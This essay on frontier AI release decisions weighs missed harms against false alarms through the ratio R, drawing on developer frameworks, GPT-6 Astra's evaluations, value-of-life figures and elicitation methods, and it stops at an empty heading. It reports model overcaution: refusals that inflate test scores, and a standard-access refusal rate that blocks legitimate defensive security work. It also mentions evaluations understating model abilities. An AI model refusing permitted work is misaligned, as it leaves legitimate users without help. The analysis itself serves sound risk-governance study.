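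No company gave a risk tolerance that combined severity with probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. xAI set its limit for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company said how likely such harm would have to be before it held a model back. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance.

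No developer appears to publish a cost ratio either. Readers could calculate a ratio from a full risk tolerance, which may be a reason not to publish the tolerance. Suppose a company said it would hold any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. It might have to hold nearly every model, and if it were balancing costs against benefits, it would be valuing the release at only $100,000. A company that valued the release at $100 million and counted only the financial damage would accept a 10% chance, a figure it would have trouble defending in public.

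Other industries do publish such figures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, and they often omit a safety margin, although the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. The margin should allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, later improvements to the model, and users who get around its safeguards. These are all reasons to think risk estimates tend to be too low, so adding the margin would not be double counting.

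The same review notes that Meta's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks mention weighing risks against benefits, but only to a limited extent. It also warns that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify. This is a good reason not to treat any single value of R as exact, but a developer that decides without choosing a value still acts as if R were within some range.

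### Precaution in the tests of GPT-6 Astra

A developer can also favour one error by how it scores its tests. OpenAI's High level in biology means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to judge whether GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. But the model refuses some dangerous questions, and a refusal does not show whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI counted refusals as correct and called the resulting score a conservative upper bound on performance.

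| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Score with refusals counted as wrong | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The rule changed the result of only one test. Astra passed two thresholds with refusals counted as wrong and three with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, and said laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It did not say whether two passes would have been enough.

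The tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so its scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasive answers. To reach 80%, the model would have needed to answer 10 of those 16 correctly. Guessing among the four options would have given it about 4. If OpenAI had excluded those 16, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. The High result on this test therefore seems reasonable unless the model refused mainly the questions it could not answer.

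But the rule can produce false alarms. A model that refused every question would score 100%, regardless of its capability. OpenAI acknowledges that safety training, rather than greater capability, caused most of the sharp rise in some of Astra's scores.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes the rule as a choice about which error to prefer. She considers the choice defensible but objects that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a technical decision. Readers can tell from the word "conservative" which error OpenAI was trying to avoid, but not how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed harm.

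OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level in biology, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Where it had trained Astra to refuse, OpenAI reported results from a version that does not refuse, which largely avoids having to guess what a refusal means. Astra scored below the provisional thresholds on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The closest result was 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600, for predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. OpenAI also says its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer with a very high R might have wanted a larger gap before ruling out the Critical level.

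OpenAI put the burden of proof the other way round for cybersecurity. In August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI strengthened its internal controls and paused work that did not meet them. It later concluded that the model had reached that level, so the precaution was not a false alarm.

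A developer that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a capability is in effect using a low but unspecified cut-off probability. If it considers a capability ruled out below 5%, and the safeguards would prevent the harm, the missed harm must be at least 19 times as bad as adding the safeguards needlessly. At 1%, it must be at least 99 times as bad. Needless safeguards are usually less harmful than a needless hold on the model. If they are a tenth as harmful, a ratio of 99 for safeguards corresponds to an R of only about 10 for a hold.

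### How marginal-risk clauses lower R

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks. Anthropic reasoned that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

A clause like this reduces the cost of a missed harm by leaving out any harm that would have happened anyway. If attackers could do a share s of the harm with a competitor's model, R falls to (1 − s) × R. With an initial R of 50, the cut-off probability changes as follows:

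| Share of harm possible with a competitor's model | R after the discount | Cut-off probability p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 25 | 3.8% |
| 80% | 10 | 9.1% |
| 98% | 1 | 50% |

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over competitors. A close race can lower R in two ways. Holding a model prevents less harm if a rival will soon offer something similar, and a false alarm does more damage if the developer loses its position in the market. If the first effect reduces R from 50 to 10 and the second doubles the damage from a false alarm, R falls to 5 and p* rises to 16.7%. The developer would then release models that it would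 have held if it were well ahead, though the danger is the same.

There is a good case for counting only marginal risk. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model deprives legitimate users of it and protects hardly anyone. Regulators sometimes use comparative standards too. European transport rules, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art.

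The main objection is the one that Koessler and colleagues raise, that every developer can point to the others. Suppose two developers have similar models, with a 5% chance that both are dangerous and a 95% chance that both are acceptable. If the models are dangerous, the first release does 50 units of harm and the second adds 10. Holding an acceptable model costs its developer 1. Each developer then faces these expected costs:

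| | The other developer holds | The other developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Release** | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Each developer does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If both hold, the total expected loss is 1.9. If both release, it is 3.0, but each developer counts only 0.5 because it assumes the other will release, so two-thirds of the expected harm is left out of both developers' calculations.

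The argument for a discount therefore depends on whether the competitor's model is already available. If a competitor has published model weights that nobody can withdraw, the harm they make possible will remain even if another developer holds back. If the competitor is only expected to release its model, applying the discount can help bring that release about. Meta's 2025 framework has a related weakness. Stelling and colleagues report that Meta would stop development only for a model that could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet that condition.

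Developers also choose different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves with each release lets risk creep up. If each release raises total risk by 10%, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6, although no single increase looks large.

### When developers publish both error rates

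Developers can measure both errors more easily for individual requests than for whole releases. For a request, a missed harm is a harmful answer to a dangerous question, and a false alarm is a refusal to answer a harmless one. OpenAI reports both kinds of error for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

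| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: requests refused that should be | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

On both tests, Astra is safer than Sol but refuses more harmless requests. These results qualify the claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra improved on both counts. That claim concerned a broader set of difficult requests, and the system card reports slightly more needless refusals in biology.

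In OpenAI's test, the share of severe requests handled safely rose by 5.5 percentage points, while needless refusals rose by 1.1 points. If one biology request in 1,000 is severe, this change is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 200 times as bad as a needless refusal. If one in 100 is severe, the figure is about 20. With SecureBio's results, the figures are about 220 and 22. Most people would probably accept any of these ratios if the harmful answer could help someone make a biological weapon.

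These figures would be lower bounds on OpenAI's own ratio only if OpenAI could have released Astra with Sol's pattern of refusals and chose not to. Astra was also better trained to resist attempts to get round its refusals, so the two models differ in more than how readily they refuse. The ratio is also not an R for the release decision, since a single harmful answer may do much less damage than the release of a dangerous model.

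OpenAI's different rules for different users could provide better evidence of these weights. The company refuses requests more readily from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and less readily from vetted cybersecurity professionals. In one test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of a software attack under standard access, and 92% under vetted access. Defenders use such demonstrations to check which flaws are serious, so the standard setting blocks a lot of legitimate work.

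OpenAI could treat the two groups differently even if it weighs the two errors the same way for both, because vetted users are presumably less likely to be malicious. Suppose that 2% of such requests from the public were malicious, compared with 0.1% from vetted users. Refusing the public would then imply that helping an attacker is at least 49 times as bad as refusing a defender, and helping vetted users would imply that it is at most 999 times as bad. Both decisions come from the same developer and concern the same task, so there is less doubt about motives and kinds of harm. But the upper limit could be higher for the public, because vetted users are easier to hold accountable and may do less damage if they misuse the model.

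## Listing and valuing the consequences of each error

A developer's past decisions show, at most, the range of R it has been using. To work out what R should be, an analyst has to list the consequences of each error, value them in a common unit, and divide the total for a missed harm by the total for a false alarm. Leaving out a consequence can distort R as much as misjudging its value, though people will argue mostly about the values.

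### What the ledger should contain

| Consequence | Who bears it | For how long | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed harm** | | | |
| Deaths | People exposed to an attack or accident, most of whom had no say in the release | Permanently | No |
| Economic damage | Firms, households, insurers and taxpayers | Days to years | Mostly, at a cost |
| Stolen data, attack tools and copied weights | Anyone whom attackers can reach | As long as they stay useful | Rarely |
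| Lost trust | The developer, its competitors, and people who stop using helpful tools | Often years | Slowly and in part |
| **False alarm** | | | |
| Delayed benefits | Users and the people they serve, such as patients | The length of the hold, or longer if later work depends on the model | Mostly, but not for a patient who dies waiting |
| Defenders denied a tool | Organisations with unrepaired software flaws, and their customers | Until release, or until someone finds the flaws another way | The delay ends, but a break-in during it may do lasting damage |
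| Lost revenue | The developer's owners and staff | The length of the hold, or longer if customers do not return | In part |
| Users moving to less careful suppliers | Those users, and people exposed to weaker safeguards | Often longer than the hold | In part |

Irreversibility affects several entries, so it does not need a row of its own. A developer can end a needless hold on release as soon as better evidence arrives, which limits the harm from the delay. A developer that sells access can also withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but one that has published the weights cannot, so it has to count the harm from every later year in which attackers can use the copies.

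The analyst also has to decide which consequences count. Koessler and colleagues note that counting only harm within 12 months would suit a company's business cycle but leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop. They also suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects, such as harm by malicious users, and leave out indirect ones, such as harm to workers whom AI displaces. The same boundaries should apply to benefits. An analyst who counts ten years of scientific progress but only one year of attacks will make R too low. Increases in risk should be measured in absolute terms because, as Koessler and colleagues note, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

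Some losses to the developer are not losses to society. If a customer buys from a competitor during a hold, the developer loses the sale but the competitor gains it. Compensation is also a transfer, since the victims receive what the developer pays. Including both the damage and the compensation in the total loss to society would count the same loss twice. The developer's own accounting undercounts that total because it leaves out whatever other people lose and cannot recover from the developer.

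### Putting a value on a death

Economists use the *value of a statistical life* to compare deaths with money. It is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $70 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is $7 million. In *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a review for the European Maritime Safety Agency, Spouge and Skjong (2015) prefer the term "value of preventing a statistical fatality", because the figure covers small changes in risk and does not put a price on any identifiable person. They describe several ways to estimate it, all with weaknesses.

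| Method | What the analyst measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | The earnings or tax payments lost when someone dies | Retired people count for almost nothing |
| Stated preference | What people say in questionnaires that they would pay | The choices are hypothetical and the probabilities unfamiliar |
| Revealed preference | The extra pay that workers get for riskier jobs | Workers may not know the risks or have safer jobs to choose from |
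| Life quality | The point at which safety spending does more harm, by diverting money from things like health care, than good | National averages hide who bears the risk |

In 2012 dollars, the value governments placed on preventing a road death ranged from about $0.1 million in the EU country with the lowest figure to $2.8 million in the UK and $9.1 million in the United States. Spouge and Skjong attribute the variation to differences in method and national income. Some European countries still used the human capital method, which Spouge and Skjong consider largely discredited because people value life for its own sake. Maritime regulators were using $3 million, and updating that figure with the life quality method raised it to about $7 million. Injuries can be added to the same total as fractions of a death. The maritime rules count a serious injury as a tenth of a death and a minor one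 as a hundredth.

National figures for the value of preventing a death are hard to apply to AI because attacks cross borders. Using the figure from each victim's own country would usually count a death in a poor country for less than one in a rich country. Using one figure for everyone avoids this. A harder problem is that the figures come from small changes in small risks, so multiplying one of them by a million may not show how much people would pay to prevent a pandemic.

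### Inferring acceptable risk from daily life

Regulators can also use revealed preference to infer an acceptable level of risk without putting a price on that risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, some looked at the risks people accept in common activities such as driving. Others looked at the risks society accepts from industries with similar benefits, as the US nuclear regulator did when it compared nuclear power with coal.

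But drivers benefit from their journeys and have some control over the danger. People who lose power after an attack on the grid may have neither. British safety limits partly reflect this difference by allowing workers ten times as much risk as the public. People may also put up with a risk only because they have no good alternative. Spouge and Skjong report that British and American regulators dislike the phrase "risk acceptance" because it implies that the people exposed have agreed to the risk.

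A risk that seems trivial to each person can be large in total. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calculates that a constant extra risk of death of one in a million per year would shorten the average life by about a day. Few people would change their plans to avoid that. If an AI model imposed the same risk on 8 billion people, it would kill an average of 8,000 a year.

### The maritime ratio of deaths to revenue

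Maritime regulators needed a limit on deaths that accounted for how much good a ship does. They took the ratio of deaths to revenue in aviation, which had high safety standards and open reporting, and applied it to ships. Spouge and Skjong updated the calculation with figures for 2012, when 414 people died in airline accidents. After excluding freight revenue, they got 0.73 deaths per billion dollars of revenue.

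A ferry with 1,000 passengers earns about $50 million a year from tickets. At the aviation ratio, that revenue corresponds to an average of 0.037 deaths a year, or one every 27 years. Spouge and Skjong spread this average over accidents of different sizes, making an accident that kills ten times as many people a tenth as likely, and set the upper limit at ten times the result. An accident that kills 100 or more people on this ferry is intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 2,000 per year.

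The method has limits even for the industries it was meant for. Skjong and Eknes (2002), in *Societal risk and societal benefits*, say it does not suit activities of high economic value that employ few people in remote places, such as offshore oil production. AI developers also earn a lot of revenue per employee, but most of the people they put at risk work elsewhere.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much good an AI model does. At the 2012 ratio, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would be allowed to cause 7.3 deaths a year. At the 1990–94 ratio of 5.1 deaths per billion dollars, it would be allowed to cause 51. The sevenfold difference comes entirely from changes in aviation. A developer that gave its weights away would be allowed to cause no deaths, however useful the model was. If competition halved the price of access and use stayed the same, the permitted number of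 deaths would halve, even though users would be better off.

The original aim was sensible, because a limit that ignores benefits can give absurd results. When Dutch authorities applied their limits for industrial sites to Schiphol airport, Spouge and Skjong report, the airport greatly exceeded them. They argue that the limits did not fit airports and could not be used to judge whether Schiphol was acceptable. An AI regulator therefore needs some measure of benefit, and that measure should include what users gain beyond the price they pay.

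### A ledger for a one-month delay

Cost-benefit analysis tries to account for every consequence by adding them all up. Suppose a developer is ready to sell access to a model that is good at finding flaws in software. It could release the model now or spend a month on safeguards that would prevent any serious harm. The figures below are all hypothetical, and those for a missed harm are averages over dangerous models, including ones no attacker would ever use. For example, the 100 deaths could represent a 10% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

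| Hypothetical entry, in millions of dollars | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarm** | | |
| Users get the benefits a month late | 0 | 50 |
| Defenders repair flaws a month late | 0 | 30 |
| The developer loses profit, some of it to competitors | 40 | 10 |
| Some users move to less careful suppliers | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **40** | **100** |
| **Missed harm** | | |
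| 100 deaths at $7 million each | 0 | 700 |
| Economic damage | 0 | 4,000 |
| Later harm from stolen data and attack tools | 0 | 300 |
| Lost trust | 200 | 100 |
| Compensation paid to victims | 240 | 0 |
| Minus the cost of delay, which release avoids | −40 | −100 |
| **Total** | **400** | **5,000** |

For society, R is 5,000/100, or 50, and the cut-off probability p* is 2.0%. For the developer, R is 400/40, or 10, and p* is 9.1%. If the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, releasing it is better for the developer than waiting, but worse for society.

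Making the developer pay for all $5 billion of harm to others would overcorrect. Its R would rise to 129, well above society's, because the developer would bear all of that harm but only part of the cost of a false alarm. In this example, compensation of $1.84 billion would give the developer the same R as society.

The result also depends on how much harm the month's work would prevent. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, society's R falls to 24.5. If the developer planned to publish the weights, attackers could keep using their copies after the month ended. If this made the total harm six times as large, R would be 305 and p* would be 0.3%.

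Adding all the consequences into one total can hide important choices. Spouge and Skjong warn that a single net figure conceals the value placed on deaths, which is a good reason to list deaths separately. They also note that relabeling a cost as a reduced benefit can change the ratio of benefits to costs. With R, the analyst can avoid this problem by asking whether each consequence occurs when the model is dangerous, when it is acceptable, or in both cases. Analysts also usually discount future losses. At 3% a year, a loss in 50 years counts for 23% as much as the same loss today, so permanent harms can almost disappear from the total.

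### How much one entry can move R

The table shows what happens to society's R when one entry is ten times smaller or larger and the rest stay the same.

| Entry | R if the entry is ten times smaller | R if the entry is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Economic damage | 14 | 410 |
| Deaths | 44 | 113 |
| Lost trust | 49 | 59 |
| Users' delayed benefits | 92 | 8.3 |
| Defenders' delayed repairs | 69 | 13 |

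At a 5% chance of danger, the developer should wait if R is above 19. A tenfold change in deaths or lost trust would not alter that decision. The decision would change if economic damage were ten times smaller, or if either the users' or the defenders' losses were ten times larger. The analyst should therefore spend most of the time on these three entries.

The value of a statistical life is disputed, but the choice has little effect on R here. R is 43 at $0.1 million per death and 52 at $9.1 million. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, however, deaths might make up nearly all of the loss, and R would then rise almost in proportion to the value chosen.

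Taking that value from the maritime ratio would be a mistake. At 0.73 deaths per billion dollars, airlines earned about $1.4 billion for each death, but this does not mean that preventing a death is worth $1.4 billion, because the figure is an average for the whole industry, while the value of a statistical life concerns the next small reduction in risk. Using $1.4 billion per death in the ledger would raise R from 50 to about 1,400.

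Errors in several entries can also combine. If economic damage is ten times larger than estimated and users' delayed benefits are ten times smaller, R is about 750. If both errors go the other way, R is 1.7. Such combinations are less likely than either error alone, but an analyst who reports only "R = 50" claims to know far more than the ledger supports. A range, with the entries responsible for it, would be more useful to the decision-maker.

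### Extra weight for large accidents

The ledger treats a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to 100 certain deaths. The Dutch nuclear rule mentioned earlier is much stricter about large accidents, because its permitted probability falls with the square of the number killed:

**permitted probability per year = 1 / (1,000 × deaths²)**

TU Delft describes limits of this kind with a base point, which sets how strict they are overall, and a slope, which sets how fast they tighten as the number of deaths rises. The slope is 2 for the Dutch limit and 1 for the maritime one. The Dutch limit therefore decreases quadratically, though Koessler and colleagues call the decrease exponential.

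| Deaths in one accident | Permitted probability per year | Probability × deaths | Implied weight of each death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

With a slope of 1, the third column would be the same in every row. Under the Dutch rule, it falls tenfold from each row to the next, as if each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counted 100 times as much as a death in an accident that kills ten.

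If all the deaths come from attacks that kill 1,000 people, this weight raises their entry in the ledger from $700 million to $70 billion. R rises from 50 to 743, and p* falls to 0.13%. If the same average came from separate attacks that each killed ten people, R would stay at 50. The starting point for the extra weight is partly arbitrary. If it were 100 deaths instead of ten, R for the attacks that kill 1,000 people would be 113.

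The limit on group risk is legally binding for Dutch reactors, according to *Handreiking VOBK* (2025), a draft guideline from the country's nuclear regulator, ANVS. Spouge and Skjong would treat such limits only as guidelines. They cite surveys in which the public did not want to give extra weight to accidents with many deaths when the questions separated the number of deaths from issues such as blame and lack of control. They also cite theoretical work in which such limits tended to lead to more deaths overall than cost-benefit analysis did. For instance, a limit for each ship could lead operators to replace one large ship with several small ones that are more dangerous in total. A limit for each AI model could have a similar effect if developers split one capable model into several specialised ones.

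There is still reason to worry more about a large attack than about many small ones, because it could overwhelm hospitals or leave a government unable to respond. An analyst who can estimate these effects should list them as separate harms and not also add a weight for the number of deaths, which would count them twice. A weight makes more sense for consequences that nobody can estimate, and the analyst should then report R both with and without it.

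### Harms that cannot be traded

Some people will object to the whole exercise, arguing that no amount of convenience or profit can make up for a death. Philosophers call values *incommensurable* when they cannot be compared on a common scale. Koessler and colleagues doubt how far anyone can weigh the benefits of scientific advances against the harms of discrimination or disinformation. This objection is about whether such trades are justified, so it could be right even if much of people's resistance to them is psychological.

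Taken literally, the objection makes R infinite. Since p* = 1/(1 + R), the cut-off probability is then zero, and a developer may not release any model that has any chance of being dangerous. No test can reduce that chance to zero, so the rule forbids every release.

It also overlooks deaths caused by holding a model. Suppose that, during the month's delay in the example, criminals use a flaw that defenders would otherwise have repaired to shut down a hospital, and two patients die. If only deaths count, a missed harm causes a net 98 deaths (100 minus the two that release would prevent) and a false alarm causes two. R is then 49, so refusing to trade lives for money does not make R infinite when both errors cause deaths.

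Someone defending the objection can reply that a constraint need not apply at every probability. We accept tiny risks of killing other people whenever we drive, but we may still think it wrong to impose a large risk for profit. The rule could be that no benefit justifies releasing a model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. Below that threshold, developers would weigh the harms against the benefits.

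A constraint of 0.1% is different from setting R at 999, although both give the same cut-off. If the benefits of release became ten times larger, R would fall to about 100 and p* would rise to about 1%, but the constraint would stay at 0.1%. It is also harder for a developer to justify exceeding the constraint. Koessler and colleagues think that limits set in advance may prevent companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable.

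The reply is a good one, but somebody still has to choose a limit of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. That choice depends partly on how many useful models the limit would block. Koessler and colleagues similarly say that benefits should always count in defining a limit, even if they should not count in applying it. The constraint should also cover the combined risk of all releases, since risk accumulates across them.

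Constraints can also protect particular people, which a total cannot do. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits on risks to people in schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could likewise set a separate limit on the risk to hospital patients, even if the total harm from a release was small compared with its benefits.

If the only problem is that people can't agree on a price for one of the harms, the analyst can leave it out and use the break-even ratio to find how large it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the model in the ledger has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Waiting is then worthwhile only if R is above 99, but R is 50 when calculated from the priced entries alone. To justify waiting, the missing harm would have to be as bad as losing another $4.9 billion.

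## Asking people for the ratio and checking their answers

Besides calculating R by adding up the values in a ledger, an analyst can ask people to weigh the two errors against each other. This can serve as a check on the ledger, or help when nobody can agree on a value for some of its entries. The answers mean little unless everyone is weighing the same two errors. The examples here use the two from the ledger: a needless one-month hold on a useful model, and the release of a dangerous model, which leads on average to 100 deaths and $4 billion of damage.

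| Method | Sample question | What the analyst gets | Burden on the respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratio | How many needless one-month holds would you accept to prevent one such release? | R | One question, but a hard one |
| Indifference probability | If 20 in 1,000 models like this one are dangerous, would you release it or hold it for a month? | p*, which converts to R | About five short questions |
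| Swing weighting | Which would you most want to avoid: 100 deaths, $4 billion of damage or a year's delay? If that counts for 100 points, how many do the others get? | A weight for each consequence | A long discussion, usually with a facilitator |
| Discrete choice experiment | Which of these two release policies do you prefer? | Average weights for a group | Roughly 10 to 20 questions |
| Comparing error tables | Which of these two sets of test results would you rather have? | A range for one person's R | About 20 comparisons |
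| Ranking outcomes | Put these five results in order, worst first. | Upper and lower bounds on R | One task, but every pair matters |
| Required detection rate | What share of dangerous models must the test catch? | Bounds on R, if the analyst knows the test and the base rate | One question |

### Narrowing the ratio by bisection

Some fields have rough estimates of how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. For auditors judging whether a company will go bankrupt, Lombardo and colleagues cite one estimate that missing a bankruptcy is about 35 times as costly as a false warning, and another that puts the ratio between 10 and 50. But most people find it hard to give such a number. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) asked ten people whether it was worse for a test to miss many cancers or to raise many false alarms. All ten could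 say which was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

Yes-or-no questions are easier, and a few of them can locate R by bisection, which halves the remaining range with each answer. Suppose the analyst is confident that R is between 1 and 1,024. The first question is, "Would you accept 32 needless one-month holds to prevent one such release?" On a logarithmic scale 32 is the midpoint, because it is 32 times the bottom of the range and a thirty-second of the top. If the respondent says yes, R is above 32 and the next question uses 181. If the respondent says no, the next question uses 5.7. One respondent's answers might run like this:

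| Number of holds in the question | Answer | Remaining range for R | Matching range for p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% to 50% |
| 32 | Yes | 32 to 1,024 | 0.1% to 3.0% |
| 181 | No | 32 to 181 | 0.5% to 3.0% |
| 76 | No | 32 to 76 | 1.3% to 3.0% |
| 49 | Yes | 49 to 76 | 1.3% to 2.0% |
| 61 | No | 49 to 61 | 1.6% to 2.0% |

After five answers, the top of the range is only 1.24 times the bottom. If the range were halved on a linear scale instead, the first question would use a ratio of about 512, and the range for someone whose R is 5 would still run from 1 to 33 after five answers.

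The last answer or two may be false precision, since few people can tell 49 holds from 61. The analyst should stop when the respondent starts to hesitate and record the range where they were unsure. Bisection also can't recover from an early mistake. Someone whose R is 10 but who says yes at 32 will only be asked about higher numbers after that. Two extra questions well outside the final range, at 16 and 200 for example, would catch this. Starting some respondents at 8 and others at 128 would show whether the first number people hear pulls their answers towards it.

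### Asking for a probability instead

In the indifference method, the analyst describes a model, states the probability that it is dangerous, and asks the respondent whether to release it or hold it. The analyst then changes the probability until the respondent cannot choose. That probability is the respondent's p*, and R is (1 − p*)/p*. Someone who cannot choose at 2% has an R of 49.

This is closer to the decision a release committee faces, but respondents have to distinguish very small probabilities, which is difficult. Moving from 1% to 0.5% doubles R from 99 to 199, though both may feel like "unlikely". Phrasing the chance as "10 in 1,000 models like this one" probably helps. Respondents may also distrust the stated figure and privately assume a higher one, and the analyst will then mistake their caution about the estimate for a high R. The analyst should ask what they think the real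 chance is.

People's ratios can differ widely. In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) described ductal carcinoma in situ, a breast abnormality that sometimes becomes an invasive cancer and sometimes never does any harm. They asked American women whether they would want treatment at various chances of its becoming invasive. At a 1% chance, 42% chose treatment, which implies that they thought failing to treat a real threat was at least 99 times as bad as treating needlessly. At a 33% chance, 22% did not choose treatment, which implies a ratio of about 2 at most. Some of these women may have misjudged the probabilities, but only large errors would explain a fiftyfold gap.

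### Weighing the consequences separately

In swing weighting, the respondent compares swings, which are changes in each consequence from its best level to its worst. Suppose the consequences are deaths (from 0 to 100), economic damage (from nothing to $4 billion) and delay (from none to 12 months). The respondent gives 100 points to the swing they would most want to avoid and scores the others against it. If deaths get 100 points, damage 60 and delay 8, a missed harm counts for 160 points. If each month of delay is equally bad, a one-month hold counts for a twelfth of 8 points, or about 0.67. R is then about 240.

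This method shows which consequences a person's R depends on, so two people who disagree can find out whether they disagree about deaths or about delay. Its weakness is that the points are meaningful only relative to the stated ranges. If the analyst had set the range for delay at none to one month, the respondent should have given it 0.67 points. But a respondent who thinks "delay matters a little" and again writes down 8 would get an R of about 20 instead of 240, even though their views hadn't changed.

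### Choosing between policies

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between packages that differ in several ways, without stating any weights. The analyst then fits a statistical model to find the weights that best explain their choices. The US Food and Drug Administration also uses this method. For AI, respondents might choose between a release policy that leads to 40 needless holds and one dangerous release over ten years, and another that leads to 10 needless holds and two dangerous releases. Anyone who prefers the first policy has an R above 30.

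*Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (Hall, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a ratio from people's choices. In the study, 250 women in England and Wales each made 12 choices between two hypothetical screening tests and no screening. The tests differed in cancer deaths, false positives, false negatives and overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). In the fitted model, one more death per 10,000 women lowered a test's attractiveness by 0.14 units, and one more false positive lowered it by 0.000681 units. Dividing the two gives about 205 false positives per death avoided (95% confidence interval 162 to 249).

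That figure describes the group, and an individual woman's ratio could be very different, because the estimated spread between women in how much they minded a false positive was about as large as the average. Nearly half of the women (47%) also called the task difficult or very difficult. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,018 people in the UK. The median time for the whole survey was 15 minutes in a paid group and 23 minutes in an unpaid one. Of the 1,620 people who opened it, 465 left before the choices began and another 74 left during them. People who stay to the end may be more comfortable with numbers than those who leave.

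### Comparing error tables

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that finds one person's ratio from their choices alone. The respondent sees the errors a test makes at two cut-offs and picks the better result. Suppose one cut-off gives 5 missed harms and 190 false alarms per 1,000 models, and another gives 2 missed harms and 400 false alarms. Someone who prefers the second result accepts 210 more false alarms to prevent 3 missed harms, so their R is at least 70. The program then chooses the next pair to narrow the range. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) justifies using comparisons by arguing that people are often inaccurate when they rate a single option by itself.

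Ali and colleagues built the first working version and tried it on the ten people who could not state a ratio. The task was cancer diagnosis, using results from a real dataset of 699 breast samples. Each round offered four comparisons among five cut-offs and halved the range in which the best cut-off could lie. After five rounds, the program calculated each person's weights. The ratios ranged from 1.8 to 31, and six of the ten had a ratio of 6 or 7.

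The participants then answered 15 more comparisons without knowing that these were a check. The calculated weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, and at least 87% for nine of the ten people. This is encouraging, but the sample was tiny, and Ali and colleagues didn't compare the weights with a simpler method. If using a ratio of 6 for everybody had predicted the choices just as well, the individual ratios would add little.

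A developer should adapt their search before using it. It divided the scale of p* evenly from 0 to 100% and stopped when the range was about 3 percentage points wide. The lowest cut-off it could report was 1.6%, so it could not produce an R above 63. That limit may be acceptable for cancer tests, but a release committee would need to search on a logarithmic scale. Participants also wanted a description of what each error would mean for a patient, and AI respondents would presumably need one even more.

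### Getting bounds from rankings and targets

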